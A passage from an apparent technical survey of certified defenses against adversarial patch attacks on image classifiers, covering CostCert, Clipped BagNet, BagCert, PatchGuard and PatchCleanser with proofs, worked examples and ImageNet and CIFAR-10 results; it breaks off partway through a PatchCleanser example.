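An attack can reduce the lead by up to 2Δ, so a clean image is sure to stay certified after an attack if its lead starts at about 4Δ. For 19-pixel columns and 32×32 patches on 224-pixel images, this is a lead of about 200 out of 224 votes. This helps explain why a recent voting defense certified 41.2% of clean ImageNet images in the MRCert experiments, but only 12.1% were sure to stay certified after an attack.

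### Keeping the true label among the top k

Some systems, such as a shopping app that lists products matching a photograph, show several candidate labels. A useful guarantee for them is that the true label stays among the k labels with the most votes. Earlier tests compared the true label with one rival at a time and allowed the attacker to change all Δ votes in each comparison. This does not weaken the guarantee for k = 1, because the attacker has to lift only one rival above the true label. For larger k, the attacker has to lift several rivals, and the tests count the same votes again for each one.

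Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, removed this double counting with a method called CostCert. For a given patch location, the defender discards the votes of all the copies that the patch touches. Let a_t be the number of votes left for the true label and a_y the number left for a rival y. To push the true label out of the top k, the attacker needs k rivals with at least a_t votes each, since the test counts ties against the true label. If r rivals already have that many, the attacker must lift another k − r. The cheapest choice is the k − r strongest of the remaining rivals, at a total cost of

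the sum of (a_t − a_y) over those k − r rivals.

If r is already k or more, the attacker needs no votes. The attacker controls at most Δ votes, so the true label is safe if the attacker needs more than Δ votes at every patch location.

In the authors' example, 17 copies give nine votes to "panda", four to "dog" and four to "cat", and a patch touches three copies that voted "panda". Six, four and four votes remain. The older test adds three votes each to "dog" and "cat", so both reach seven and the test cannot rule out "panda" falling to third place. But that would take six votes, and the attacker controls only three. Even raising both rivals to a tie with "panda" at six would take 2 + 2 = 4 votes, so a patch at this location cannot push "panda" out of the top two.

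The gain grows quickly with k. On ImageNet, with a transformer as base classifier and patches covering 2% of the pixels, Zhou and colleagues obtained these results from the same votes:

| Labels shown | Clean accuracy | Certified, one rival at a time | Certified, CostCert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 80.2% | 47.2% | 52.8% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 49.8% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 87.7% | 52.1% | 66.4% |

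CostCert also gives useful guarantees for patches that affect more than half of the votes. A 96×96 patch touches 114 of the 224 columns. Even if all 224 originally voted for the true label, only 110 of those votes remain, and the attacker can put another label first. But pushing the true label out of the top two would require giving two other labels at least 110 votes each, or 220 in total, and the attacker controls only 114. The validation set contains 2,365 images with such a unanimous vote. For these images, the one-rival test can guarantee only that the true label stays in the top 1,000, which includes every class.

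The guarantee helps little when the system acts on a single label, as a car does when it reads a road sign. Even in the shopping app, an attacker may be able to put a counterfeit at the top of the list, with the genuine product somewhere below it.

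## Clipped and binary local scores: Clipped BagNet and BagCert

Derandomized smoothing runs its base classifier once for every ablated copy of the image. A network with small receptive fields produces the same kind of local evidence in one pass over the whole image. Each feature depends on only a small square of pixels, so a patch can alter only the features whose squares it overlaps. The defense must also limit the effect of each altered feature, so Clipped BagNet clips every local score to a fixed range, and BagCert turns every score into 0 or 1.

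### BagNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, designed BagNet to make a network's decisions easier to explain, without patch attacks in mind. They replaced most of the 3×3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1×1 convolutions. A 3×3 convolution widens the receptive field because it combines each feature with its eight neighbours, while a 1×1 convolution uses one position at a time and leaves the field unchanged. After two 3×3 convolutions, each output depends on a 5×5 square of the input, but if one of the two is 1×1, the square is only 3×3. They built versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

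BagNet computes 2,048 numbers for each square and uses a linear classifier to turn them into one score per class. It then averages each class's scores over all the squares. The average ignores where the squares are, so the network treats the image as a bag of local features. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of only five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. BagNet often recognizes the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people in the photographs tend to be holding the fish.

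Local features are enough to classify many ImageNet images. The true label was among BagNet's top five predictions for 80.5% of images with 17-pixel receptive fields and 87.6% with 33-pixel fields. Small fields reduce accuracy more when only the top prediction counts. In experiments by Xiang and colleagues, the 17-pixel BagNet had 56.5% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50.

### Why a plain average is unsafe

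On a 224×224 image, the 17-pixel BagNet computes a grid of 26 × 26 = 676 features, whose receptive fields are 8 pixels apart. If the patch is p pixels wide, the fields are r pixels wide and neighbouring fields are s pixels apart, the patch overlaps at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

fields in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32×32 patch therefore reaches at most 6 × 6 = 36 features, about 5% of the total.

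With a plain average, corrupting 5% of the features can be enough to change the prediction. Suppose the true class leads a rival by 2 points per feature on average, or 1,352 points in total. The attacker can cancel this lead by shifting the difference by about 38 points in each of the 36 features, or by 1,352 points in a single one. Scores in an ordinary network have no fixed limit, and real patches produce extremely large ones. Since pixel values are bounded, interval propagation could in principle compute a limit, but it might be far too loose to help.

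Capping the scores removes this option, and it may not cost much accuracy. Brendel and Bethge set every local score of the 33-pixel BagNet to 0 or 1, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, top-five accuracy on ImageNet stayed within 3 to 4 points of normal. Xiang and colleagues got more mixed results when they limited scores to the range from 0 to 5:

| Network | ImageNette, no limit | ImageNette, 0 to 5 | CIFAR-10, no limit | CIFAR-10, 0 to 5 |
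|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 97.2% | 94.1% | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 95.9% | 87.9% | 85.4% | 64.5% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 92.5% | 73.8% | 76.4% | 57.1% |

Their explanation is that a network with small receptive fields gets few of its local predictions right, so the correct ones need high scores to outweigh the rest. The effect is stronger on CIFAR-10, where a small square often shows nothing recognizable even to a person. However, these networks were trained without a limit on their scores, and a network trained with the limit can adapt to it.

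### Clipped BagNet

Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues published Clipped BagNet in 2020. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defense passes each local score u through the function

tanh(0.05u − 1)

before averaging. The result always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 20 becomes 0, a score of 40 becomes 0.76, and a score of 1,000 becomes a number just below 1. The attacker therefore gains almost nothing by pushing a score beyond 100 or so.

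For the proof, suppose the patch spoils k features. Let δ be the true class's lead over its strongest rival when the defender adds up the clipped scores of the unaffected features only. At worst, each spoiled feature gives the true class nearly −1 and the rival nearly 1, which reduces the lead by at most 2. The true class therefore stays ahead if

δ > 2k.

Clipped BagNet's test has the same factor of 2 as the test for derandomized smoothing, but for a different reason. In smoothing, the lead includes the touched copies, whereas Clipped BagNet's δ excludes the spoiled features. Its factor of 2 is the width of the score range, from −1 to 1. If scores ranged from 0 to 1, the test would be δ > k.

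The guarantee is sound but hard to obtain. For example, a feature that scores 10 for the true class and 0 for the rival scores −0.46 and −0.76 after clipping, so it adds only 0.30 to the lead, while a spoiled feature can subtract up to 2. With 36 spoiled features, the lead from the 640 features the patch leaves alone must exceed 72. That would take 241 features like this one, even if the rest favored neither class.

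Xiang and colleagues report 49.5% clean and 7.1% certified accuracy for Clipped BagNet on ImageNet with 2% patches. On the easier ImageNette, its certified accuracy was 60.9%. For 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, they report 9.3% certified accuracy, while Zhou and colleagues, in their MajorCert paper, quote 16.2% from earlier literature. Both figures are low for a network with more than 83% clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to training, because Clipped BagNet's network was trained only to classify clean images.

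### BagCert's worst-case map

*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduced BagCert, which trains the network for certification from the start. Its region scorer is a convolutional network with small receptive fields, similar to BagNet, but it ends in a step function that turns negative outputs into 0 and all others into 1. The output is a grid of cells, each with a 0 or 1 for every class. A cell may support several classes or none, which is useful when a small square could belong to either a cat or a dog. The aggregation rule adds up the cells for each class, and the class with the highest total is the prediction.

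For a patch at location l, let R(l) be the set of cells whose receptive fields overlap the patch. The defender computes the grid for the clean image, then sets every cell in R(l) to the worst case, 0 for the true class and 1 for every other class, and leaves the remaining cells unchanged. If the true class still has the highest total, no patch at l can succeed, because a real patch cannot make the true class's total lower or any other class's total higher than in this worst case.

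The same argument works for any aggregation rule in which more support from a cell never lowers a class's total. Metzen and Yatsura call this general test Condition 3.1, and it reduces to counting when the rule is a simple sum.

### Conditions 3.2 and 3.3

Let d_y be a cell's value for the true class minus its value for a rival y, so that d_y is 1, 0 or −1. In the worst-case map, every cell in R(l) has d_y = −1, so together they contribute −|R(l)|. The true class wins if the other cells more than make up for this. Condition 3.2 therefore requires, for every rival y and every location l,

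sum of d_y over the cells outside R(l) > |R(l)|.

Condition 3.3 avoids checking each location. Let R_max be the largest number of cells that a patch can touch anywhere. The condition requires, for every rival y,

sum of d_y over all cells > 2R_max.

Any image that passes Condition 3.3 also passes Condition 3.2. No cell has d_y above 1, so the cells in R(l) contribute at most R_max to the total lead. Removing them leaves a lead of more than 2R_max − R_max = R_max, which is at least |R(l)|.

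Condition 3.3 is the same as the derandomized smoothing test, except that it uses cells instead of ablated copies and handles ties differently. With 7-pixel receptive fields one pixel apart, a 5×5 patch touches at most (5 + 7 − 1)² = 121 cells, the same as the number of 7×7 blocks it would overlap in derandomized smoothing.

Suppose a patch touches 16 cells and the true class leads its closest rival by 30 over the whole grid. Condition 3.3 does not certify the image because it requires a lead of more than 32. It sets this threshold to cover the case where all 16 cells in a window support the true class and not the rival. If the defender checks every window and finds that none contributes more than 10 to the lead, the cells outside any window contribute at least 20. That is more than 16, so Condition 3.2 certifies the image.

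Xiang and colleagues give an example that is small enough to check by hand. Eleven local predictions stand in a row, where C is correct and W is wrong:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The attacker can change any three neighbouring predictions. Eight predictions are correct and three are wrong, so the lead is 5, short of the 6 that the smoothing test requires. But the wrong predictions are spread out so that any three neighbours include one, and the attacker gains nothing by changing it. The best attack therefore leaves six correct predictions against five wrong ones, and the true class still wins.

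Using Condition 3.2 instead of Condition 3.3 on the same trained models raised BagCert's certified accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and from 18.9% to 22.9% on ImageNet. Clean accuracy stays the same because the choice of condition affects only the proof.

Checking every location is also fast. The defender builds a table in which each entry is the sum of all the values above and to the left of it. Computing the sum over any rectangle then takes four lookups, whatever its size. Condition 3.3 remains useful when the affected cells do not form a rectangle and there are too many possible locations to check individually.

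### Training for a large lead

Training adjusts the weights according to how small changes in them would affect the loss. With the step function, this effect is nearly always zero, because a small change almost never moves an output across the step. Metzen and Yatsura therefore keep the step for computing scores but use the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, to compute the adjustments.

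The loss comes from Condition 3.3. Let D be the true class's smallest lead over any rival. For one fixed patch size, a natural loss would be 1 if D is at most 2R_max and 0 otherwise, but the designer would then have to choose the patch size before training. Metzen and Yatsura instead average this loss over all values of R_max from 0 to some maximum R, which gives

loss = 1 − min(D, 2R)/(2R).

With R = 256 and D = 256, for example, the image passes for values of R_max up to 128, half of the range, so the loss is 0.5. The loss reaches zero when D = 2R, and a larger lead doesn't reduce it further. If D is negative, the true average would stay at 1, but the formula keeps rising as D falls, so misclassified images also provide a gradient for training.

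BagCert's training loss divides the lead by the number of cells and stops rewarding increases beyond a margin M. On CIFAR-10 the grid has 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells, so M = 0.5 rewards leads of up to 512. This is twice the 256 cells that a 10×10 patch can touch with 7-pixel fields. The resulting model certified a useful share of images for patches up to about that size, without retraining. A smaller margin generally gave higher clean accuracy.

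On ImageNet, training tended to get stuck early at nearly constant scores for all cells and classes. Metzen and Yatsura added a second term to the loss that rewards a clear gap between the leading class and the runner-up.

The paper also tests smoother alternatives to the step function, with five training runs for each. The step function trained stably every time. With a sigmoid, four of the five runs collapsed to chance level. A softmax, which forces each cell's class scores to add up to 1, was stable but less accurate. The paper suggests that this constraint is too strict for small, ambiguous regions.

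### Receptive fields and certification time

Metzen and Yatsura tested five receptive fields on CIFAR-10. The cell counts below follow from the overlap formula for a 5×5 patch. The times are for certifying all 10,000 test images on one GPU and come from slides by Yatsura and Metzen (2021) with the same title as the paper.

| Receptive field | Cells touched, of 1,024 | Share of cells | Certification time |
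|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 81 | 7.9% | 39.0 s |
| 7×7 | 121 | 11.8% | 40.6 s |
| 9×9 | 169 | 16.5% | 43.2 s |
| 11×11 | 225 | 22.0% | 45.9 s |
| 13×13 | 289 | 28.2% | 48.5 s |

The 7-pixel field with M = 0.5 gave the best result, 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy. The paper gives this model's certification time as 43.2 seconds, but the table lists that figure for the 9-pixel field. The discrepancy is small compared with the 788 seconds that block smoothing took. Column smoothing was faster than both methods, at 28 seconds.

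BagCert is only about 19 times as fast as block smoothing, even though it needs one pass instead of 1,024. Its single pass takes about as long as fifty passes of the smoothing network, probably because BagCert uses a much wider network and keeps the full 32×32 resolution throughout.

The best receptive field size for certification may be smaller than the best size against actual attacks. Metzen and Yatsura attacked their models with 5×5 patches, placing each patch where Condition 3.2 left the smallest lead. Accuracy under this attack was highest at slightly larger receptive fields than certified accuracy was. The patches usually flipped the cells in the middle of the affected window, but flipped those near its edge much less often, because there the patch covers only a corner of the receptive field. The proof counts all of these cells as lost. Metzen and Yatsura suggest that interval bounds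 on the local scores could recover some of them, though this would require extra passes through the network.

The ImageNet experiments used receptive fields of 17, 25 and 29 pixels, and the smallest gave the 22.9% certified accuracy. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took about seven minutes. The grid has 56 × 56 = 3,136 cells, and by the overlap formula a 32×32 patch touches at most 144 of them. Condition 3.3 therefore requires a lead of just over 9% of the cells, but only 18.9% of images reached it. The main difficulty is probably distinguishing a thousand classes using only 17-pixel squares.

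Zhou and colleagues later applied the same per-location test to the votes of a stronger network, a vision transformer, in their experiments for CostCert. They did not run Clipped BagNet itself with a transformer, because its design is tied to BagNet.

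## PatchGuard: removing the highest-scoring window of features

For each class, PatchGuard removes the small region of the feature grid with the most evidence for that class, then compares the classes on the evidence that remains. It sets no upper limit on local scores, unlike Clipped BagNet and BagCert, which leave the corrupted features in the sum and limit how much each one can contribute. Xiang and colleagues released the first version in May 2020 and presented the defense at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. PatchGuard certified 26.0% of ImageNet images against patches covering 2% of the pixels, more than three times as many as Clipped BagNet.

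PatchGuard combines a network that has small receptive fields with a secure aggregation rule. In *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Xiang and Mittal mention clipping and the median as possible rules, but PatchGuard uses a stronger one called robust masking.

### The size of the window

The window has to cover every feature that the patch can corrupt, so its width in features comes from the overlap formula for BagNet:

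w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

Here p is the patch width, r the receptive field width and s the distance between the starts of neighbouring fields. As in derandomized smoothing, a field could overlap the patch from p + r − 1 starting positions, but fields start only at every s-th pixel.

For the 17-pixel BagNet and a 32×32 patch, the result is exactly 6, so the window is 6×6 on the 26×26 feature grid. A 33×33 patch would require a 7×7 window. For CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues enlarge the images to 192×192 because BagNet works poorly on small ones. A 5×5 patch becomes 30×30 and also needs a 6×6 window. This grid has only 22×22 features, so the patch can corrupt 7.4% of them, compared with 5.3% on the 26×26 grid.

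### Robust masking step by step

The defender does the following for each class separately:

1. Replace every negative local score with zero.
2. Add up the scores inside every possible window and find the window with the highest sum.
3. Remove the scores in that window.
4. Add up the remaining scores.

PatchGuard predicts the class with the highest remaining total. It chooses a window for each class separately, so the defender never has to decide where the patch is or whether there is one.

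The first step, clipping negative scores to zero, protects the true class. Without it, an attacker could give the true class a score of minus one million in a single feature, and that score would stay in the sum because masking removes only the highest-scoring window. On ImageNette, clipping lowered the 17-pixel BagNet's accuracy only from 95.9% to 95.5%.

When an attacker creates very large scores for a wrong class, the defender removes them along with that class's highest-scoring window. Smaller scores may survive, but the proof limits how much they can add to the class's total.

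### The upper bound on a wrong class

Suppose the patch affects a particular window W. For a given wrong class, let t be the evidence outside W, which the attacker cannot change, and e the evidence inside W, which the attacker chooses. If the window that the defender removes contains evidence e′, the class's final score is t + e − e′. There are four cases:

- **The defender removes exactly W.** Then e′ = e and the final score is t.
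- **The defender removes a window that does not overlap W.** The defender chose this window over W, so e′ is at least e and the final score is at most t.
- **The defender removes a window that partly overlaps W.** Let q₁ be the evidence in the part of the removed window outside W, q₂ the evidence in the overlap, and q₃ the evidence in the rest of W. Then e = q₂ + q₃ and e′ = q₁ + q₂. Since e′ is at least e, q₁ is at least q₃, so the final score t + q₃ − q₁ is at most t.
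- **The defender removes nothing.** This can happen if the defender sets a detection threshold T and removes the best window only when it holds more than a share T of the class's total evidence. Then e/(e + t) is at most T, which means that e is at most tT/(1 − T). The final score t + e is therefore at most t/(1 − T).

PatchGuard uses T = 0 by default, which makes the bound t in every case. A wrong class's score therefore cannot exceed the evidence for that class outside W, whatever the attacker puts in the patch.

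### The lower bound on the true class

The attacker also wants to reduce the true class's score, and with T = 0 the best way is to set all of that class's scores in W to zero. Raising any of them would increase the class's total at least as much as it increases the sum of its highest-scoring window, so the score after masking could not fall.

The defender does not know that the attacker has already erased W and removes the best remaining window, W*, as well. The true class can therefore lose two windows of evidence. The image gets a certificate if, for every position of W and every wrong class,

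true-class evidence outside both W and W* > wrong-class evidence outside W.

A 6×6 window has 21 × 21 = 441 positions on the 26×26 grid. The check needs only the clean image's local scores, because the patch cannot change anything outside W. (The published test also passes exact ties, which should be rare when the scores are real numbers.)

A row of six cells with a window of length 1 is enough to show both bounds. The true class scores 3 in every cell, and the wrong class scores 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Suppose the attacker puts the patch on the second cell, erases the true class's score there and gives the wrong class 1,000:

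| Class | Cells | Plain total | Total after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, clean image | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 | 15 |
| Wrong, clean image | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| True, attacked image | 3, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong, attacked image | 1, 1000, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1,003 | 3 |

With plain averaging, the wrong class wins, and a score of 13 instead of 1,000 would have been enough. With robust masking, the true class keeps at least 12 wherever the patch goes, and the wrong class gets at most 3. A lower score does not help the attacker. If the second cell gives the wrong class 1 instead of 1,000, that class's total is 4, and removing any cell with a score of 1 again leaves 3.

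### Comparison with BagCert's test

Equivalently, PatchGuard's certificate requires the true class's lead over a rival, measured outside W, to exceed the true-class evidence in W*. BagCert's Condition 3.2 requires the same lead to exceed the number of cells in W. If every local score is 0 or 1, the evidence in W* is at most its number of cells, so with the same scores and windows, robust masking certifies every image that Condition 3.2 certifies, and possibly more.

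The earlier row of eleven predictions, C C W C C W C C W C C, passes both tests. With windows of three, the patch can erase two of the eight correct predictions and the mask can remove two more, which leaves four. Every window contains one wrong prediction, so the wrong class has at most two left after masking. Outside any such window, the correct class also leads by four, which is more than the three cells that Condition 3.2 counts.

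Robust masking works less well on images whose evidence is concentrated in one place. If a dog's face provides nearly all the evidence for "dog", the patch can cover part of the face and the defender's mask can remove much of the rest.

### Training with a mask

After ordinary training, Xiang and colleagues add a stage they call provable adversarial training. They train BagNet for another 20 passes through the data while masking the 6×6 window of features with the most evidence for the true class, so the network learns to use evidence from elsewhere in the image and rely less on a single region.

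The table gives certified accuracy for 2% patches on ImageNet and ImageNette and 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 7.1% | 60.9% | 9.3% |
| Robust masking, ordinary training | 13.3% | 83.8% | 31.7% |
| Robust masking, training with a mask | 26.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% |

On ImageNet, the additional training contributed about twice as much to the gain as the change from Clipped BagNet to robust masking. On ImageNette, most of the gain came from robust masking. The training did not reduce clean accuracy on any of the three datasets, and raised it from 93.9% to 95.0% on ImageNette.

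### Receptive field size

The choice of receptive field involves the same trade-off as in BagCert. For the patches used here, the window formula gives the same window sizes on both datasets:

| Receptive field | Window | ImageNette clean | ImageNette certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 5×5 | 91.8% | 82.8% | 75.6% | 51.7% |
| 17×17 | 6×6 | 95.0% | 86.7% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
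| 33×33 | 8×8 | 96.3% | 86.0% | 89.0% | 42.7% |

The 17-pixel network certified the most ImageNette images, by a small margin. The 33-pixel network's certified accuracy was 0.7 points lower, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points higher, a trade many users would accept. The 9-pixel network was worse on both measures. A patch can corrupt fewer of its features, but each feature apparently covers too little of the image for that advantage to compensate.

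On CIFAR-10, the choice of network depends more on patch size. The 9-pixel network certified the most images against 5×5 patches, though its clean accuracy was 13 points lower than the 33-pixel network's. Against 8×8 patches, it certified 37.5% of images, compared with 20.6% for the 33-pixel network. The 17-pixel network was slightly better than both against 2×2 patches.

### The detection threshold

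With T = 0, the defender removes a window from every clean image, which looks wasteful. A higher threshold avoids most of these removals but lets an attacker who stays below it keep some evidence. Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of the threshold on ImageNette with the 17-pixel BagNet and 2% patches. The second column follows from the bound t/(1 − T).

| Threshold T | Bound on a wrong class | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False detections on clean images |
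|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t | 95.0% | 86.7% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.25t | 94.2% | 79.9% | 22.9% |
| 0.4 | 1.67t | 95.3% | 68.0% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.5t | 95.5% | 38.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.8 | 5t | 95.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 1 | none | 95.5% | 0% | 0% |

Removing a window from every image lowers clean accuracy by only half a point. In a separate test, Xiang and colleagues masked each 6×6 window in turn, using the same window for all classes. The undefended network's average accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.8%, and for 92.7% of images its classification was correct under every mask. A higher threshold would gain little, so T = 0 is the obvious choice.

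Clean accuracy is lowest at T = 0.2, probably because the defender masks some classes but not others at that value. A true class with concentrated evidence can lose its highest-scoring window while a wrong class with more scattered evidence loses nothing. The dip is larger on CIFAR-10, where accuracy falls from 84.5% at T = 0 to 80.5% at T = 0.2, then rises to 85.1% at T = 0.4.

The published certificate also has a gap when T is above zero. It assumes that the attacker's best option is to erase the true class's evidence, but adding evidence can push a window over the threshold and cause the defender to remove clean evidence too. Suppose six cells each score 2, the window length is 2, T = 0.6 and the patch covers the first two cells. If the attacker erases both, the other four cells hold 8 in total. The highest-scoring window holds half of that, which is below the threshold, so the defender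 removes nothing and the certified lower bound is 8. If the attacker instead sets the first cell to 0 and the second to 10, the window covering the second and third cells holds 12 out of 18, which is above the threshold. The defender removes that window, which leaves the true class with only 6. The certified accuracies for thresholds above zero may therefore be too high. The problem does not affect T = 0, which Xiang and colleagues use for their main results.

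### Which local scores to add up

The defender can apply robust masking to three kinds of local score. Logits are the network's raw, unbounded scores. Confidences are logits rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the classes. Predictions are 1 for each feature's top class and 0 for every other class.

Xiang and colleagues tried all three with BagNet and with the column-based network from derandomized smoothing, in which each column counts as one feature. These are the ImageNette results for 2% patches:

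| Local score | BagNet clean | BagNet certified | Column network clean | Column network certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 95.0% | 86.7% | 92.1% | 68.9% |
| Confidences | 87.9% | 77.9% | 92.1% | 79.9% |
| Predictions | 85.8% | 74.1% | 91.8% | 79.4% |

The best choice among logits, confidences and predictions depends on how the network was trained. BagNet learns to add logits across the whole image, so a few features can provide strong evidence and the rest very little. Confidences and predictions discard most of these differences in strength. The column network learns to classify each column separately, so its training doesn't make logits comparable across columns. Its clean accuracy is about the same with all three, but its certified accuracy is 11 points lower with logits than with confidences. Perhaps a few columns have very large logits, so the true class loses a lot of evidence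 when the patch and the mask remove them.

### Earlier defenses as special cases

Xiang and colleagues argue that Clipped BagNet and derandomized smoothing are special cases of their framework. Setting T = 1 turns off masking in both. Clipped BagNet uses logits and replaces PatchGuard's clipping with its tanh function. Derandomized smoothing treats each ablated copy as a feature and adds up the predictions, which gives the same winner as a majority vote. Levine and Feizi's version can also vote for several classes or abstain, but its local scores are still 0 or 1. BagCert also fits the framework, with a modified BagNet and a vote over its cells.

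Xiang and Mittal add later voting defenses based on vision transformers to the list, as well as PatchGuard++, in which Xiang and colleagues adapted the method to detect attacks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defense for classifiers that assign several labels to an image, uses a similar classification. It groups derandomized smoothing, BagCert and PatchGuard as small-receptive-field defenses and contrasts them with defenses that mask the image.

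The reduction reproduces how these defenses make a prediction, but it does not preserve PatchGuard's proof. At T = 1, the bound t/(1 − T) is infinite. The proof also requires local scores of at least zero, while Clipped BagNet's scores go down to −1. Each defense therefore needs its own argument for why the corrupted scores cannot change the predicted class. They share only the first step, in which the receptive field limits how many scores a patch can corrupt.

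The framework does make it possible to change the network and the aggregation rule separately. Xiang and colleagues attribute the relatively poor results of derandomized smoothing mainly to its vote count, which ignores the fact that all the corrupted votes are next to each other. Their own experiments suggest that this matters less than the network. The certified accuracies below are for the same patch sizes as before, and robust masking uses confidences with the column network and logits with BagNet:

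| Network and rule | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column network, majority vote | 14.0% | 79.1% | 56.2% |
| Column network, robust masking | 15.7% | 79.9% | 57.7% |
| BagNet, robust masking | 26.0% | 86.7% | 47.3% |

Replacing the vote with robust masking gained less than two points on every dataset. When Xiang and colleagues masked predictions, which are closest to the original votes, the gain was only 0.3 points on ImageNette and 0.6 on CIFAR-10. Switching from the column network to BagNet gained ten points on ImageNet but lost ten on CIFAR-10. Part of BagNet's advantage comes from training with a mask, which was impractical for the column network because that network processes only some of an image's columns during training.

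Masking barely improves the column network's clean accuracy either. Zhou and colleagues' MRCert paper calls the improvement over smoothing marginal, at 0.8 points on CIFAR-10.

### The limit set by small receptive fields

PatchGuard's clean accuracy on ImageNet with 2% patches was 54.6%, more than 20 points below that of an ordinary ResNet-50. Almost all of this loss comes from the network, BagNet, which is only about two points more accurate without masking than PatchGuard. A better aggregation rule alone could therefore recover very little of the loss.

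PatchGuard loses much less accuracy when there are few classes to tell apart. On a dataset of cats and dogs, it had 97.5% clean accuracy and 91.4% certified accuracy against 2% patches, while ResNet-50 had 98.4% clean accuracy. PatchGuard can also certify that the true label stays among the top k, which holds if fewer than k wrong classes have an upper bound above the true class's lower bound. On ImageNet, it certified 26.0% of images for the top label alone, 43.8% for the top two and 52.9% for the top five. Many of the images that fail the top-label test therefore have only one wrong class that could overtake the true one.

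Xiang and Mittal thought the loss of clean accuracy was large enough to discourage real-world use, so they developed PatchCleanser, which masks the image itself and works with ordinary networks. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) still uses PatchGuard's window formula to calculate which features a patch can corrupt in a vision transformer with restricted attention, but it replaces robust masking with PatchCleanser's double masking, applied to the features. Its fastest versions certified at least 18 percentage points more ImageNet images against 2% patches than earlier defenses of similar speed, including PatchGuard.

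## PatchCleanser: masking the image twice

PatchCleanser (Xiang et al., USENIX Security 2022) avoids BagNet's loss of clean accuracy by masking the image instead of the feature grid. The defender only blanks out pixels and reads the predicted label, so any image classifier can be the base classifier. With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified more than twice as many ImageNet images as PatchGuard against patches covering 2% of the image.

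With a covering mask set, at least one masked copy of the image contains none of the patch, and a good classifier will probably label that copy correctly. But if only one mask in 36 hides the patch, the attacker may control the labels of the other 35 copies, so a majority vote does not help. PatchCleanser uses a second round of masking to decide which label to trust.

### Masks that cover every patch

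Placing a 24×24 mask at every possible position on a 224×224 image would give a covering mask set of about 40,000 masks. The defender can cover every patch with far fewer masks by making them larger and placing them further apart.

The geometry is easiest to see in one dimension. Take a row of n pixels, a patch p pixels wide, and masks m pixels wide that start s pixels apart. A mask starting at pixel i hides a patch starting at pixel j if the patch starts no earlier than the mask and ends no later. This holds for every j from i to i + m − p, which is m − p + 1 starting positions. The next mask starts at i + s, so there is no gap between the two if m − p + 1 is at least s. The narrowest mask that works has width

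m = p + s − 1.

Each mask of this width takes care of s starting positions. The patch has n − p + 1 possible starting positions in total, so k masks are enough if ks is at least n − p + 1. The smallest stride that satisfies this is

s = ⌈(n − p + 1)/k⌉.

The defender chooses k based on the available computing power, and the two formulas give the stride and the mask width. A larger patch requires wider masks but not more of them.

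In the default setting for ImageNet, n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6. The patch has 193 starting positions, and 193/6 rounds up to a stride of 33, so the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last mask starts at 160 instead of 165 so that it stays within the image. Using the same six positions vertically gives 6 × 6 = 36 square masks. Each mask has four times the area of the patch and hides about 8% of the image.

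### The three exits

PatchCleanser processes an image as follows:

1. Apply each of the 36 masks separately and classify the 36 copies. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label. Then take each mask that gave a different label, keep it in place, and add each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. If all 36 of these copies get the same label, return it.
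3. If no dissenting mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

One of the second masks is always the same as the first, and applying it again changes nothing. So if the two-mask labels all agree, they must match the label the classifier gave with the dissenting mask in the first round.

The label from one mask can override the label from the other 35 because a second round of masking helps show whether that mask removed the whole patch. If it did, the second masks only hide parts of a clean image, and a good classifier will usually keep giving the same label. If some of the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will hide all of it, and the label will probably change.

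### A clean image and an attacked one

In a photograph of a dog that fills much of the frame, each mask hides a small part of the dog or some of the background. The classifier labels all 36 masked copies "dog", so PatchCleanser returns "dog" after 36 passes through the network.

Suppose the attacker adds a 32×32 patch whose top left corner is at row 40 and column 100. The masks that start at row 33 cover every row of any patch starting at rows 33 to 65, and the masks that start at column 99 cover every column of any patch starting at columns 99 to 131. Only the mask that starts at row 33 and column 99 hides the whole patch.

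The classifier labels the copy with this mask "dog". The neighbouring mask, which starts at column 66, hides all but the last two columns of the patch. Suppose those two columns are enough to make the classifier label that copy "fox", and that it labels the other 34 copies "cat".

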